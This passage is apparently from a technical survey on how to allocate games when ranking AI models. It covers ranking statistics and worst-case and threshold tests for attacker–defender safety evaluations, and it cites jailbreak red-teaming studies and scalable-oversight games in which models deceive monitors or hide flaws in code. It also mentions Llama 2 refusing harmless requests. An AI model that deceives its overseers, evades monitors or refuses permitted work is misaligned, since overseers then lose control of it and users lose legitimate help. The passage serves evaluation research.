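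When the models form a cycle, no order can agree with every pairing. The guarantee is then only that the result will probably match what the same sorter would have produced with perfect knowledge of which model beats which. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the models start in the order A, B, C, merge sort first matches B with C, then A with B, and returns A, B, C. If they start in the order B, C, A, it returns B, C, A. Both results satisfy the guarantee, although they rank different models first.

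### From recorded preferences to games

In games, the evaluator would choose starting positions instead of prompts. Predicting which positions will separate two models is probably harder than predicting preferences between written answers, because a game can develop in many ways. Until someone tests such predictions, the figures for random prompts (12% to 27% of the data) are a better guide than those for chosen prompts (7% to 22%).

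The test adapts easily to games. A draw leaves both gamblers' wealth unchanged. To balance the sides, the evaluator can run two games with the roles swapped and treat them as one result, so that one win each counts as a draw. If games differ in price, the best α for each pairing is proportional to both the price of a game and the number of games needed.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found that a test which treats every item as independent can produce false verdicts when results come from the same conversation. On real benchmarks, such tests did so even when comparing a model with itself. Gao and colleagues instead combine dependent results into a single block before placing the next bet. In the Game Arena poker matches, each 100-hand episode would be one block. They also warn that changing the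 random seed does not make runs independent if the runs share a cache or other state at the model's provider.

Like Swiss pairing, sorting takes longer than a fixed schedule. Merge sort can run separate branches at the same time, but its last merge has to run one pairing at a time.

### Reporting only the order that the games support

A sorting algorithm returns a complete order even when the data cannot support one. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that, among ten PPE models, only 22 of the 45 pairings had a win rate significantly different from 50% in the full data. Their ranking put 10 pairings in the wrong order, and 9 of those were among the other 23.

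*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves such pairings unresolved. Its method, SERPANT, runs a betting test in each direction for every pairing and reports only the differences that pass. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs of models unranked. The chance that the report ever contains a false claim stays below α, however often the evaluator looks at it. SERPANT also uses earlier results to choose later comparisons, as in a tournament, and has a version for finding the top few models.

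SERPANT uses a higher threshold to cover all the pairings at once. Ten models have 90 ordered pairs, so the wealth has to reach 90/0.05 = 1,800 instead of 20. This takes only 2.5 times as many games per pairing, because the number of games depends on the logarithm of the threshold. SERPANT can also infer that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. This relies on the models having a consistent order.

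For the four-model example, the threshold is 240. With the best bets, about 150 games are enough to show that A and B each beat both C and D. Separating A from B takes about 1,100 more games, and separating C from D takes another 6,800. An evaluator with 1,000 games could therefore report that A and B are the top two models, but not which of them is better.

When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave SERPANT as much data as adaptive quicksort had used for its full ranking, SERPANT resolved none of the LMArena pairings, 0.6% of those in PPE and 37% of those in UltraFeedback. They attribute this to SERPANT spreading its comparisons over every unresolved pairing, which is part of the reason. SERPANT also needed much stronger evidence to resolve a pairing, while quicksort had to order every pair whatever the evidence. Their version of SERPANT sampled all the unresolved pairings in each round,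 so it may not have benefited from the tournament-style selection that Gu and colleagues describe.

Khosravi and Huo show that testing whole orders instead of separate pairs lets an evaluator confirm slightly more true differences between models from the same evidence. In simulations with six models, the gain was about 7% early on and at most 3% by the end. Their method also gives each model a range of possible ranks and lets the evaluator stop testing a model once the question about that model is answered. On one benchmark, deciding which of 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. However, the method needs every model to answer the same questions and have a single average score, so it does not apply directly to games between models.

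## When no single ranking fits: estimating the whole table of results

A sorting algorithm returns an order even when the models form a cycle and no order is correct. Researchers who approach evaluation through game theory estimate the table of win rates instead. They see a ranking as only one possible summary of the table, and they think the limited games should go to the pairs of models whose win rates could change the summary.

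### Nash averaging

The table shows the percentage of games that the model in each row wins. Rock, Paper and Scissors form a cycle, and all three beat a weaker model, Straw.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Straw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 30 | 70 | 90 | 63 |
| Paper | 70 | – | 30 | 60 | 53 |
| Scissors | 30 | 70 | – | 60 | 53 |
| Straw | 10 | 40 | 40 | – | 30 |

Rock has the best average, but only because it beats Straw more heavily than the other two do. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way of scoring models, called Nash averaging, that ignores such easy wins:

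1. Convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 70% becomes 0.85, and 50% becomes 0.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of models, such as half Rock and half Paper. A player's payoff is the average log-odds of its mix against the other player's.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium, a mix that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, take the most evenly spread one.
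4. Score each model by its average log-odds against that mix.

In this example, the equilibrium gives Rock, Paper and Scissors a weight of one third each. All three score 0, and Straw scores −1.00, which corresponds to a win rate of about 27%.

The equilibrium also shows where more games would help. After 40 games per pairing, Straw's score would have a standard error of about 0.23 and would already be more than four standard errors below the others, so more games against Straw would be wasted. But if Rock turned out to beat Paper, Rock would beat every other model and the equilibrium would consist of Rock alone. The remaining games should therefore go to the three pairings in the cycle.

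Sometimes the scores depend heavily on one close pairing. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C beats A 50.1% of the time, the three models form a cycle and all score 0. If A beats C 50.1% of the time, A is the best model and B's score drops to −1.5, although none of B's own results have changed. By the 95% rule used earlier, telling these two cases apart would take almost a million games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way, and they warn that the method is adversarial and gives the user no control over which opponents count most.

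### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) scores models by how they would fare in an evolving population, rather than by an equilibrium. In the simplest version, every member of the population uses the same model. Occasionally one member switches to another model chosen at random, which then either takes over the population or dies out. A model's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it.

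With n models, the chance of moving from one model to a particular other model in one step is

1/(n − 1) × (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)),

where m is the size of the population and d is the new model's win rate against the old one minus the old one's win rate against the new. The parameter α sets how strongly results affect survival. With α = 10 and a population of 50, Paper takes over from Rock 98% of the time once a member tries it, while Rock practically never takes over from Paper. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

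In the four-model table, the population moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. It can leave Straw for any of the others but never returns. The scores are therefore a third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors, and zero for Straw.

When α is large, α-Rank scores depend only on which side of each pairing is more likely to win. If Paper beat Rock 90% of the time instead of 70%, the Nash equilibrium would shift to 22% Rock, 22% Paper and 56% Scissors, but the α-Rank scores would stay the same. An evaluator using α-Rank can therefore stop playing a pairing once the stronger side is clear. But α-Rank is just as sensitive as Nash averaging to pairings that are almost even.

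### Near-copies of the same model

Companies often release several versions of a model that play almost identically. Suppose two copies of Paper join the four-model table. Scissors beats each copy 70% of the time, and Rock loses to each copy 70% of the time. Scissors' average rises from 53% to 60% and Rock's falls from 63% to 50%, so Rock drops from first place to behind both Scissors and Paper. A Bradley-Terry fit to a round-robin has the same problem, because it ranks models by their total wins.

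Adding exact copies does not change the scores in Nash averaging. The three copies of Paper share the one-third weight that Paper had in the equilibrium before. Copies do change the scores in α-Rank. The population can now switch from Rock to any of three copies of Paper, so it leaves Rock three times as quickly, and the scores become 3/7 for Scissors and 1/7 for Rock and for each copy of Paper.

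Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the equilibrium approach to tests in which the tasks can also be near-copies. In their three-player game, the "king" and the "rebel" each choose a language model, and the third player chooses a prompt. The king does well when a judge prefers its model's answer, the rebel when the judge prefers the rebel's, and the prompt player when the two answers differ clearly in quality. The rebel gets the worst possible payoff for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

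Such a game can have many equilibria, and the usual way of choosing one starts from a mix that gives every option equal weight. This brings back the problem of copies, because if one of two options has nine copies, the starting mix gives that option and its copies ten elevenths of the weight. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual measure of how evenly a mix is spread with one that treats options as copies if they lead to the same payoffs whatever the other players do.

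Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen far from first place after 250 copies, but it still came first in the equilibrium ratings after 500. The guarantee doesn't hold for near-copies, but the rankings changed only gradually when these were used instead of exact copies. Liu and colleagues caution that the judge may favour its own answers, so the experiment is better evidence about robustness to copies than about which model is best.

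The ranking still depends on the choice of equilibrium. One version of the method ranked the top three models separately, while another, which lets the players coordinate their choices, tied them. The method also saves no games, because it needs the full table. With eight judgements for each prompt and pair of models, this experiment took 544,000 judgements. Near-identical starting positions cause the same problem in an adversarial capability test, but filling in the table would take whole games instead of judgements.

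### Choosing games for α-Rank

The methods of Balduzzi and colleagues and of Omidshafiei and colleagues start from a table of known win rates. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) shows how to choose games when the table is still uncertain. Its method starts from the response graph, which has a point for every combination of models that can fill the roles. An arrow connects any two combinations that differ in only one player's model, and it points to the combination that is better for that player.

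For example, suppose attackers A1 and A2 face defenders D1 and D2. A1 succeeds 60% of the time against D1 and 30% against D2. A2 succeeds 40% of the time against D1 and 50% against D2. If A1 faces D1, the defending side does better by switching to D2. The attacking side then does better by switching to A2, the defending side by switching back to D1, and the attacking side by switching back to A1. These four switches form a loop, so neither attacker is best against both defenders.

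Rowland and colleagues' algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, plays games until it knows the direction of every arrow:

1. List every pair of combinations that differ in one player's model.
2. Choose a combination that appears in at least one unresolved comparison.
3. Play one game with it, and update its average result and confidence interval.
4. Remove a comparison from the list when the confidence intervals of its two combinations no longer overlap.
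5. When the list is empty, calculate α-Rank from the averages.

They tried four rules for step 2:

- **Uniform:** choose at random among all the combinations in unresolved comparisons.
- **Uniform-exhaustive:** choose an unresolved comparison at random and play both its combinations until it is resolved.
- **Valence-weighted:** favour combinations that appear in many unresolved comparisons, with a probability proportional to the square of that number.
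- **Count-weighted:** choose the combination with the fewest games so far.

With suitably wide intervals, all the arrows are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If Δ is the smallest gap between the two results in any comparison, the number of games needed for each combination is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(δΔ)).

With δ = 5%, reducing the smallest gap from 10 percentage points to 5 multiplies this bound by about 4.5. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% at a gap of 10 points multiplies it by only 1.5. If two combinations are exactly equal, the algorithm may never stop.

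Rowland and colleagues also give a bound on the number of games needed when every combination is played equally often. For ten models in each of two roles, a smallest gap of 10 points and δ = 5%, the bound is about 1,800 games per combination, or 180,000 in total. The bound is conservative, but it shows how many games a guarantee for the whole table can require.

They tested the algorithm by simulating games from known tables. The soccer table covered ten programs playing simulated two-a-side soccer. The poker table covered three-player Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, with three programs for each player. Both tests had a limit of 100,000 games.

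In soccer, every version with strict confidence intervals reached the game limit. The uniform-exhaustive rule used most of its games on a few very close comparisons and left many others unresolved. A larger δ led to fewer wrong arrows because the algorithm moved on to other comparisons sooner. This is another reason to cap the number of games per comparison.

Intervals designed for win-or-lose results needed fewer games than more general ones, both in poker and on randomly generated tables. On the random tables, allowing the intervals to overlap slightly cut the number of games roughly tenfold with reasonably few wrong arrows, but the guarantee no longer holds. The poker rankings varied more from run to run than the soccer rankings did. Rowland and colleagues suggest this was because more of the gaps were close to zero.

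The soccer experiment also needed many games because it treated the two sides as separate populations, which gives 900 comparisons for ten programs. The single-population version of α-Rank needs only the winner of each of the 45 pairings. Even in an example with only two options per player, using symmetry cut the number of games needed from 244 to 20.

ResponseGraphUCB resolves every arrow, including those that make no difference to the scores. If a second weak model were added to the four-model table, both it and Straw would score zero whichever was stronger, yet the algorithm would keep running games between them until it had resolved their arrow. Rowland and colleagues also show how to calculate the highest and lowest α-Rank scores each model could have, given the arrows still unresolved. An evaluator could use these ranges to stop earlier, once no unresolved arrow could change the conclusion.

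### Predicting pairings that nobody has played

The evaluator can also leave some entries unplayed and predict them from the rest. The Bradley-Terry model does this with one number per model, but it cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues add two more numbers per model, u and v, and set the log-odds that i beats j at

r_i − r_j + u_i v_j − v_i u_j,

where r is an ordinary rating. If u and v are a model's coordinates on a map, each model tends to beat those that are less than half a turn ahead of it around the centre. Placing Rock, Scissors and Paper at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.99, with equal ratings, reproduces their win rates of 70% exactly.

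Suppose a new model beats Rock 70% of the time, Paper 50% of the time and Straw 60% of the time. A single rating fitted to all the results predicts that it will beat Scissors 57% of the time. If each model is instead described by three numbers, these results give the new model the same numbers as Paper, so the prediction is 30%. With 100 games in each of the three pairings, the 95% interval for that prediction would be about 22% to 40%, assuming the other models' numbers are known.

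The potential saving grows with the number of models. At three numbers per model, ten models have about 30 unknowns and 45 pairings, while 100 models have about 300 unknowns and 4,950 pairings. Keshavan, Oh and Montanari, in *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*, prove that about n log n randomly chosen entries can be enough to reconstruct an n × n table exactly, if it has a small, fixed number of underlying dimensions and no unusual structure. *Active Algorithms For Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations* (2016) reduces this to roughly n times the number of dimensions by choosing which entries to look at. Both results assume that looking at an entry reveals its exact value, whereas an evaluator needs many games to estimate one.

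*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to α-Rank, on the reasoning that models with similar skills should get similar results against the same opponents. Rowland and colleagues tried it on the soccer table and generally got the most accurate rankings by filling in the log-odds instead of the odds. They suggest using adaptive sampling when the budget covers at least one game for every combination, and prediction otherwise.

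TextArena, a collection of text-based games for language models, is an example of the second situation. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* covers 57 models and 30 games with about 38,000 matches, some involving human players. There are 47,880 possible combinations of a game and a pair of models, so the average combination has less than one match. The framework describes both models and games in terms of a few shared skills. It also separates matches that end early, because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves, from those that end in a win, draw or loss. This would be useful in a safety test because a model that loses by breaking the format may still be good at deception.

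These predictions work only if the strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern that shows up in other pairings. If one attacker has a trick that works on only one defender, the evaluator has to play that pairing to find out.

### How common cycles are

Cycles occur between game-playing programs. Omidshafiei and colleagues found many of them in the soccer table, where six of the ten programs had scores above zero. They found none among seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. But when Balduzzi and colleagues included another Go program, Zen, they found a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat a second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of those three pairings, while the model with three numbers per program predicted all three correctly.

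The evidence from language models suggests fewer cycles, at least near the top. All seven sets of human votes described earlier had a Condorcet winner, and the full set of Game Arena's Werewolf games contained no cycles.

The Bradley-Terry model can also fail without a cycle. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), Tang, Wang and Jin tested it on eight datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju, and votes comparing language models on Chatbot Arena. They fitted ratings to half the games in each dataset and a new Bradley-Terry model to the other half, then checked whether the first ratings improved the new model's predictions for that second half. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the first ratings would add nothing.

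The test rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets, although it rejected the model for Chatbot Arena only after Tang and colleagues replaced the old ratings with a different set of predictors. The Chatbot Arena dataset has about 1.5 million votes, enough to detect very small departures from Bradley-Terry. Some of the other rejections may also come from human players improving or declining over time, which a fixed version of an AI model does not do.

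Elo nevertheless often predicted the next result better than more complex models. The table shows the average prediction error. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.693. The multidimensional model gives each player several numbers, and the last column uses a separate win rate for each pairing.

| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional | Separate win rates |
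|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 27 deck types | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the error into two parts. One is the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, because the model is too simple. The other is the learning error, which is added by having to estimate those settings from the games. For Elo with N players and T games, the average learning error is at most proportional to √(N/T), even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Richer models have more settings to estimate, so they do worse when each player has few games. With enough games, the learning error almost disappears, and the richer model does better if it describes the players better.

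In their data, the richer models generally needed more than about 1,000 games per player to outperform Elo. A small round-robin can reach that point sooner because there are far fewer pairings to estimate. If ratings predict a pairing's win rate with an error of 5 percentage points, the observed win rate becomes more accurate than the prediction after about 100 games between the two AI models. If the error is 2 points, it takes about 625 games.

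On Chatbot Arena, the most relevant dataset for language models, the multidimensional model had no advantage over a single rating despite the large number of votes. Even with the best possible settings, it fitted the data almost no better. One scale therefore seems nearly enough for human votes on language models' answers, though not necessarily for games between the models.

### Checking whether one scale is enough

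Balduzzi and colleagues prove that one rating per model can reproduce a table exactly if and only if, for every three models,

ln(odds that A beats B) + ln(odds that B beats C) + ln(odds that C beats A) = 0.

In the example from the first section, A beat B and B beat C at odds of 2 to 1, but A beat C at odds of only 1.5 to 1. If those were the true odds, the sum would be 0.98, even though there is no cycle and a ranking would still be correct.

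With real results, every sum will differ from zero by chance, and ten models have 120 sets of three. A better test checks all the pairings at once. For each pairing, the evaluator squares the difference between observed and predicted wins and divides it by g × p(1 − p), where g is the number of games and p is the predicted win rate, then adds up the results for all pairings. For ten models, Bradley-Terry fits 45 win rates with nine free numbers, so if it is right, the total should be about 36 and should exceed 51 only 5% of the time.

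With 40 games per pairing, this test would almost always detect ratings that were typically wrong by 10 percentage points, but it would detect a typical error of 5 points only a little more than half the time. Passing the test is therefore convincing only if there were enough games to detect errors that matter.

The evaluator can also fit a single rating and a richer statistical model to half the games in each pairing, then compare their predictions for the other half. By this test, a single rating is enough if the richer model predicts no better, the total misfit is small, and there are enough games to make both results meaningful. The evaluator should repeat the check when new AI models are added, since the AlphaGo versions showed no cycle until Zen was added.

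## What a safety test needs to estimate, and how that changes the allocation

Ratings and Borda scores describe how a model does on average against the other models. Even if one rating per model fits the results, someone deciding whether to deploy a defender may care more about the worst case, meaning the highest success rate that any attacking model reaches against it. The average is a sensible target if the attacking model is picked at random, but an adversary who can choose the model will choose the one that works best.

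### Average, worst case and threshold

Suppose four attackers face two defenders. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| D2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

D1 is safer on average, but D2 is safer in the worst case. This could not happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because the strongest attacker would be the most dangerous for every defender. Here A4 is the strongest attacker against D1 and the weakest against D2.

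The next table shows roughly how many games it takes to answer three questions about these defenders. It applies the 95% rule used earlier to each comparison separately and assumes the evaluator knows in advance which pairings matter.

| Question | D1 against A1, A2, A3 | D1 against A4 | D2 against A1, A2 | D2 against A3 | D2 against A4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which has the lower average? | 199 | 132 | 216 | 117 | 97 | 761 |
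| Which has the lower worst case? | 0 | 82 | 43 | 64 | 10 | 199 |
| Which stay below 30% against every attacker? | 0 | 92 | 123 | 288 | 22 | 525 |

All eight pairings count equally towards the averages, so the games go fairly evenly to each. For the worst case, D1's games against A4 are enough to show that D1 is the more vulnerable defender, so its other pairings need no games. D2 has to face all four attackers, because any of them might do better against it than A4 does against D1. For the threshold question, more than half the games go to D2 against A3, the pairing closest to 30%.

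Some worst-case questions take more games to answer than this one. If A4 succeeded against D1 only 27% of the time, comparing the two worst cases would take more than 7,000 games.

An evaluator who does not know which pairings matter can use an algorithm that Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen (2016), in *Maximin Action Identification*, designed for choosing a move in a game when the opponent will pick the most damaging reply. With defenders as the moves and attackers as the replies, it keeps a confidence interval for every pairing and repeats these steps:

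1. For each defender, find the attacker whose interval reaches highest. This is the attacker that could plausibly be the most dangerous.
2. Take the defender whose highest observed success rate is lowest, and play it against its attacker from step 1.
3. Each of the other defenders also has an attacker from step 1. Of those pairings, play the one whose interval reaches lowest, because that defender could still turn out to be the safest.
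4. Stop when every attacker's interval against the leading defender lies below at least one attacker's interval against each of the other defenders.

Garivier and colleagues prove a limit on the number of games each pairing needs. A pairing needs few games if the attacker is clearly not the most dangerous one for that defender, or if the defender's worst case is clearly better or worse than its rivals'. If the example followed these limits, D1's three easy pairings would take about 3% of the games.

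### Whether a model crosses a line

Locatelli and colleagues liken finding the best options to a contest, and finding the options above a threshold to an exam. Safety decisions often look like exams. A developer may want to know whether an attacker succeeds more than 30% of the time, regardless of how it ranks against other attackers.

Their algorithm, APT, plays every option once and then always chooses the one with the smallest value of

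√(games so far) × (distance of the observed rate from the line + ε),

where ε is a tolerance. Mistakes about options within ε of the line do not count. Suppose the line is 30% and the tolerance is 2 points. An attacker with 18 successes in 40 games is 15 points above the line and scores √40 × 0.17 = 1.08. Another with 33 successes in 100 games is 3 points above and scores √100 × 0.05 = 0.50. The second attacker gets the next game, although it has already had more than twice as many. Without a tolerance, an attacker 5 points from the line would end up with about four times as many games as one 10 points away.

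An evaluator can run APT without knowing the budget in advance and stop when the money runs out. APT also works if each option has its own line, which would suit a test where some failures are more serious than others. But it gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, and declaring a dangerous model safe is usually worse than declaring a safe one dangerous. An evaluator could allow for this by setting the line lower, for example at 25% if a 30% success rate would be unacceptable.

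Locatelli and colleagues minimise the chance of making any mistake, so one misclassified model is as bad as ten. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimise the expected number of misclassified options. The second aim may be better when the budget is small, because a model very close to the threshold will probably remain uncertain however many games it gets, and those games could be used to classify several others.

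For a single defender, the question is usually whether any attacker crosses the line, and failing a defender takes less evidence than passing it. In the example, 92 games against A4 are enough to fail D1, while passing D2 takes 433 games because the evaluator has to rule out all four attackers crossing the line. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (2018) studies the reverse problem, whether the lowest of several averages is below a line, and confirms that the best allocation differs greatly depending on the answer.

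Its solution, Murphy sampling, adapts Thompson sampling. Applied to attackers, it draws a plausible success rate for each one, redraws until at least one rate is above the threshold, and then plays the attacker with the highest rate. If one attacker really is above the threshold, that attacker soon gets most of the games. If none is, the games spread out in the proportions needed to rule them all out. A matching stopping rule can combine the evidence from several attackers that all look dangerous, so the test can end before the evidence against any one of them is conclusive.

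### A study of more than 600 pairings

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) rated attackers by their average results and defenders by their worst. The study paired 22 attacking models with 29 targets, including seven closed models used only as targets. In each pairing, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attacker had up to 25 attempts per request with each of four automated methods. The pairing's score was the success rate of the most successful method.

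Covering all 638 possible pairings with a single method would take about 800,000 attempts, at 25 attempts per request.

Panfilov and colleagues scored each attacker by its average success over the targets. This score rose almost linearly with the attacker's result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored each target by the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it, because one strong attacker is enough to breach a system. That rate fell gradually as targets became more capable, then dropped quickly once a target was more capable than the strongest attacker.

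For a fixed target, success follows an S-shaped curve. Panfilov and colleagues convert both models' MMLU-Pro scores to log-odds, subtract the target's from the attacker's to get the capability gap, and fit

log-odds of success = k × gap + b.

With the median values across targets, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker scoring 62% on MMLU-Pro would succeed about 68% of the time against a target scoring 40%, 31% against a target with the same score, and 9% against a target scoring 80%. This model closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that the strengths come from a separate benchmark instead of from the games.

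If the curve were reliable, an evaluator could skip most pairings. Each target's curve has only two unknown numbers, so four or five attackers of different abilities might replace 22. Some evidence supports this. A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for leading closed models that were not used in the fit.

However, four of the 29 targets did not fit the trend. Three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were much harder to attack than their MMLU-Pro scores implied. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this was due to their safety training, which MMLU-Pro does not measure. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests. A target with poor safety training could equally be more vulnerable than predicted, and a weak model trained specifically to attack could do much better than its benchmark score suggests.

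A short check would catch errors as large as these. Suppose the curve predicts a 68% success rate, but the true rate is 20%. In a run of 20 tries, the attacker would succeed six times or fewer about nine times out of ten. If the prediction were right, a result that low would occur in less than one run in a thousand. A few games against every new target would therefore be a good use of the budget, even if the curve fills in the rest.

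Predictions at the far end of the curve need more caution. At a gap of −3.5, where the attacker is much less capable than the target, the median curve predicts a success rate of 0.1%. Panfilov and colleagues report only that success rates beyond that gap did not exceed 20%. An evaluator looking for the worst case can use the curve to decide which attackers to try first, but the most dangerous pairing may lie well above it.

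### Why the highest observed rate is too high

Suppose 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 20% against a defender, and each gets 50 tries. The true worst case is 20%, but the highest observed rate averages about 31%, because at least one attacker is likely to be lucky. If the evaluator fails any defender against which an attacker's observed rate is above 30%, this defender will fail 47% of the time.

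van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analyses this kind of error, and *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) contains a short proof that the highest observed average is never too low in expectation. The highest observed rate is at least as high as the observed rate of the truly most dangerous attacker, which is correct on average. Any other attacker that happens to overtake it can only push the maximum up.

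The error depends on the number of tries and the number of attackers. With 200 tries each instead of 50, the expected maximum falls to about 25%. With 50 tries but only five attackers, it is about 27%. A defender that has faced more attackers therefore tends to look worse, so evaluators should compare worst cases only between defenders that faced the same attackers equally often. The error is largest when the attackers are about equally good and almost disappears when one is far better than the rest. Fresh games against the leading attacker give an estimate without this upward error.

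The observed maximum can also be too low, because the most dangerous attacker may not be in the test. All the closed targets in the study by Panfilov and colleagues were more capable than every attacker, so the results give little idea of how well those targets would resist an equally capable attacker.

Even a success rate of zero can be hard to interpret. In *ACEA* (2026), a testing platform for attackers and defenders, each combination of a defence and a target gets 30 rounds. An attacker with a true success rate of nearly 10% would still fail in all 30 about 5% of the time. A zero could also mean that the attacker is incompetent, or that the judge fails to recognise successful attacks. To check for these last two problems, *ACEA* includes a defence that does almost nothing. Games against it don't help rank good defenders, but if attacks on it succeed, a zero elsewhere is more credible.

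*ACEA* also clears the attacker's memory before each pairing, so the order of pairings does not affect the results. The attacker still learns during the 30 rounds, so its average over them may understate how dangerous it is by the end, which is what matters for the worst case.

### A separate rating for each role

A model that plays both attacker and defender needs a separate rating for each role. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In their games, a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", which tries to catch or resist it. Each model got one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini.

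Engels and colleagues then compared the ratings with each model's general skill, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected role skill to be flat for models too weak to play the game, rise in a straight line above some minimum, and level off once models play about as well as the game allows. For each game, they chose the simplest version of this pattern that fitted the data well.

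In this version of Mafia, five villagers try to find one hidden opponent. Stronger models were better in both roles, but skill at detecting rose faster than skill at deceiving. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third model judges which is right. Stronger models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat.

A single rating per model would miss changes in the balance between detectors and deceivers as models get stronger. Suppose every 100 points of general skill add 80 points to a model's rating as a detector and 40 to its rating as a deceiver. If both sides of an even game switch to a model with 400 more points of general skill, the detectors gain 320 points and the deceivers 160, so the detectors now win 72% of games. With one rating per model, the prediction would still be 50%.

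The slopes also help in deciding how to allocate games. If debaters of all strengths do about equally well, the evaluator can test new judges against a few debaters instead of the whole field. This works only for estimating averages, because one debater may still be unusually good at fooling a particular judge.

A role rating can also combine several skills. In a third game, the Houdini had to hide a flaw in a computer program. Stronger models won more often, but only because their altered programs were more likely to work as required. When the flaw worked, they were no better at hiding it than weaker models. An evaluator interested in concealment should therefore count only the games with a working flaw. In all these games, the models deceived because they were instructed to, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test.

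Like Kaggle's Werewolf test, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) found that individual models played some roles much better than others. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the team's side, 1,296, but only 1,076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B was almost as good a spy, at 1,050, but had the lowest rating on the team's side, 603.

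### Choosing which games to play

The evaluator may also have to divide the budget among different games. In a study by He and colleagues, ten models played 22 social games, 18 of them competitive. In six of these, including Werewolf and Resistance, some players secretly belong to an opposing side. These hidden-role games accounted for 1,620 of the 3,778 competitive episodes, or 43%. Ranking the models on these games alone put 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the full set did. The 95% intervals did not overlap for 35 pairs, compared with 38 for the full set. The other 2,158 episodes therefore added little to the overall ranking.

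Some of this agreement is automatic because the full set includes the hidden-role games. But giving all five game families equal weight produced nearly the same overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

The savings disappear if the evaluator wants to know about a different skill. In bluffing games, Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. Rankings from the two competitive economic games had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Part of that difference is noise, because those two games could separate GPT-5-mini from the other models but could not separate the others from each other. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but first in three individual games.

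A study like this gives little information about worst cases. Each pair of models played most of the two-sided games only six times, so the standard error of a single pairing's win rate is about 20 percentage points. An evaluator looking for dangerous pairings would have to choose fewer games and play each one many more times.

Scenarios within a test raise the same issue. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a competition with 22 attacking systems and 21 defending ones, in which some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. When 21 scenarios were ranked by difficulty, the ranking for a baseline defender had a correlation of 0.95 with the average ranking for the other 20 defenders. An evaluator could use a defender that is cheap to run to find the scenarios that are hardest to defend, then concentrate the expensive games there. As with the capability curve, a defender with an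 unusual weakness could be an exception, so it would be sensible to keep some games for the other scenarios.

### Several capabilities at once

An evaluator may not want to combine deception, detection and attack into one score. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) instead look for the Pareto frontier, which excludes a model only if another model is better on every capability. The model with the highest weighted score is on the frontier however the evaluator weights the capabilities.

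Their algorithm, VB-EGE, extends the random-opponent method of active ranking:

1. Each unsettled model plays the same number of games on each capability against random opponents, which gives an estimated Borda score for each capability.
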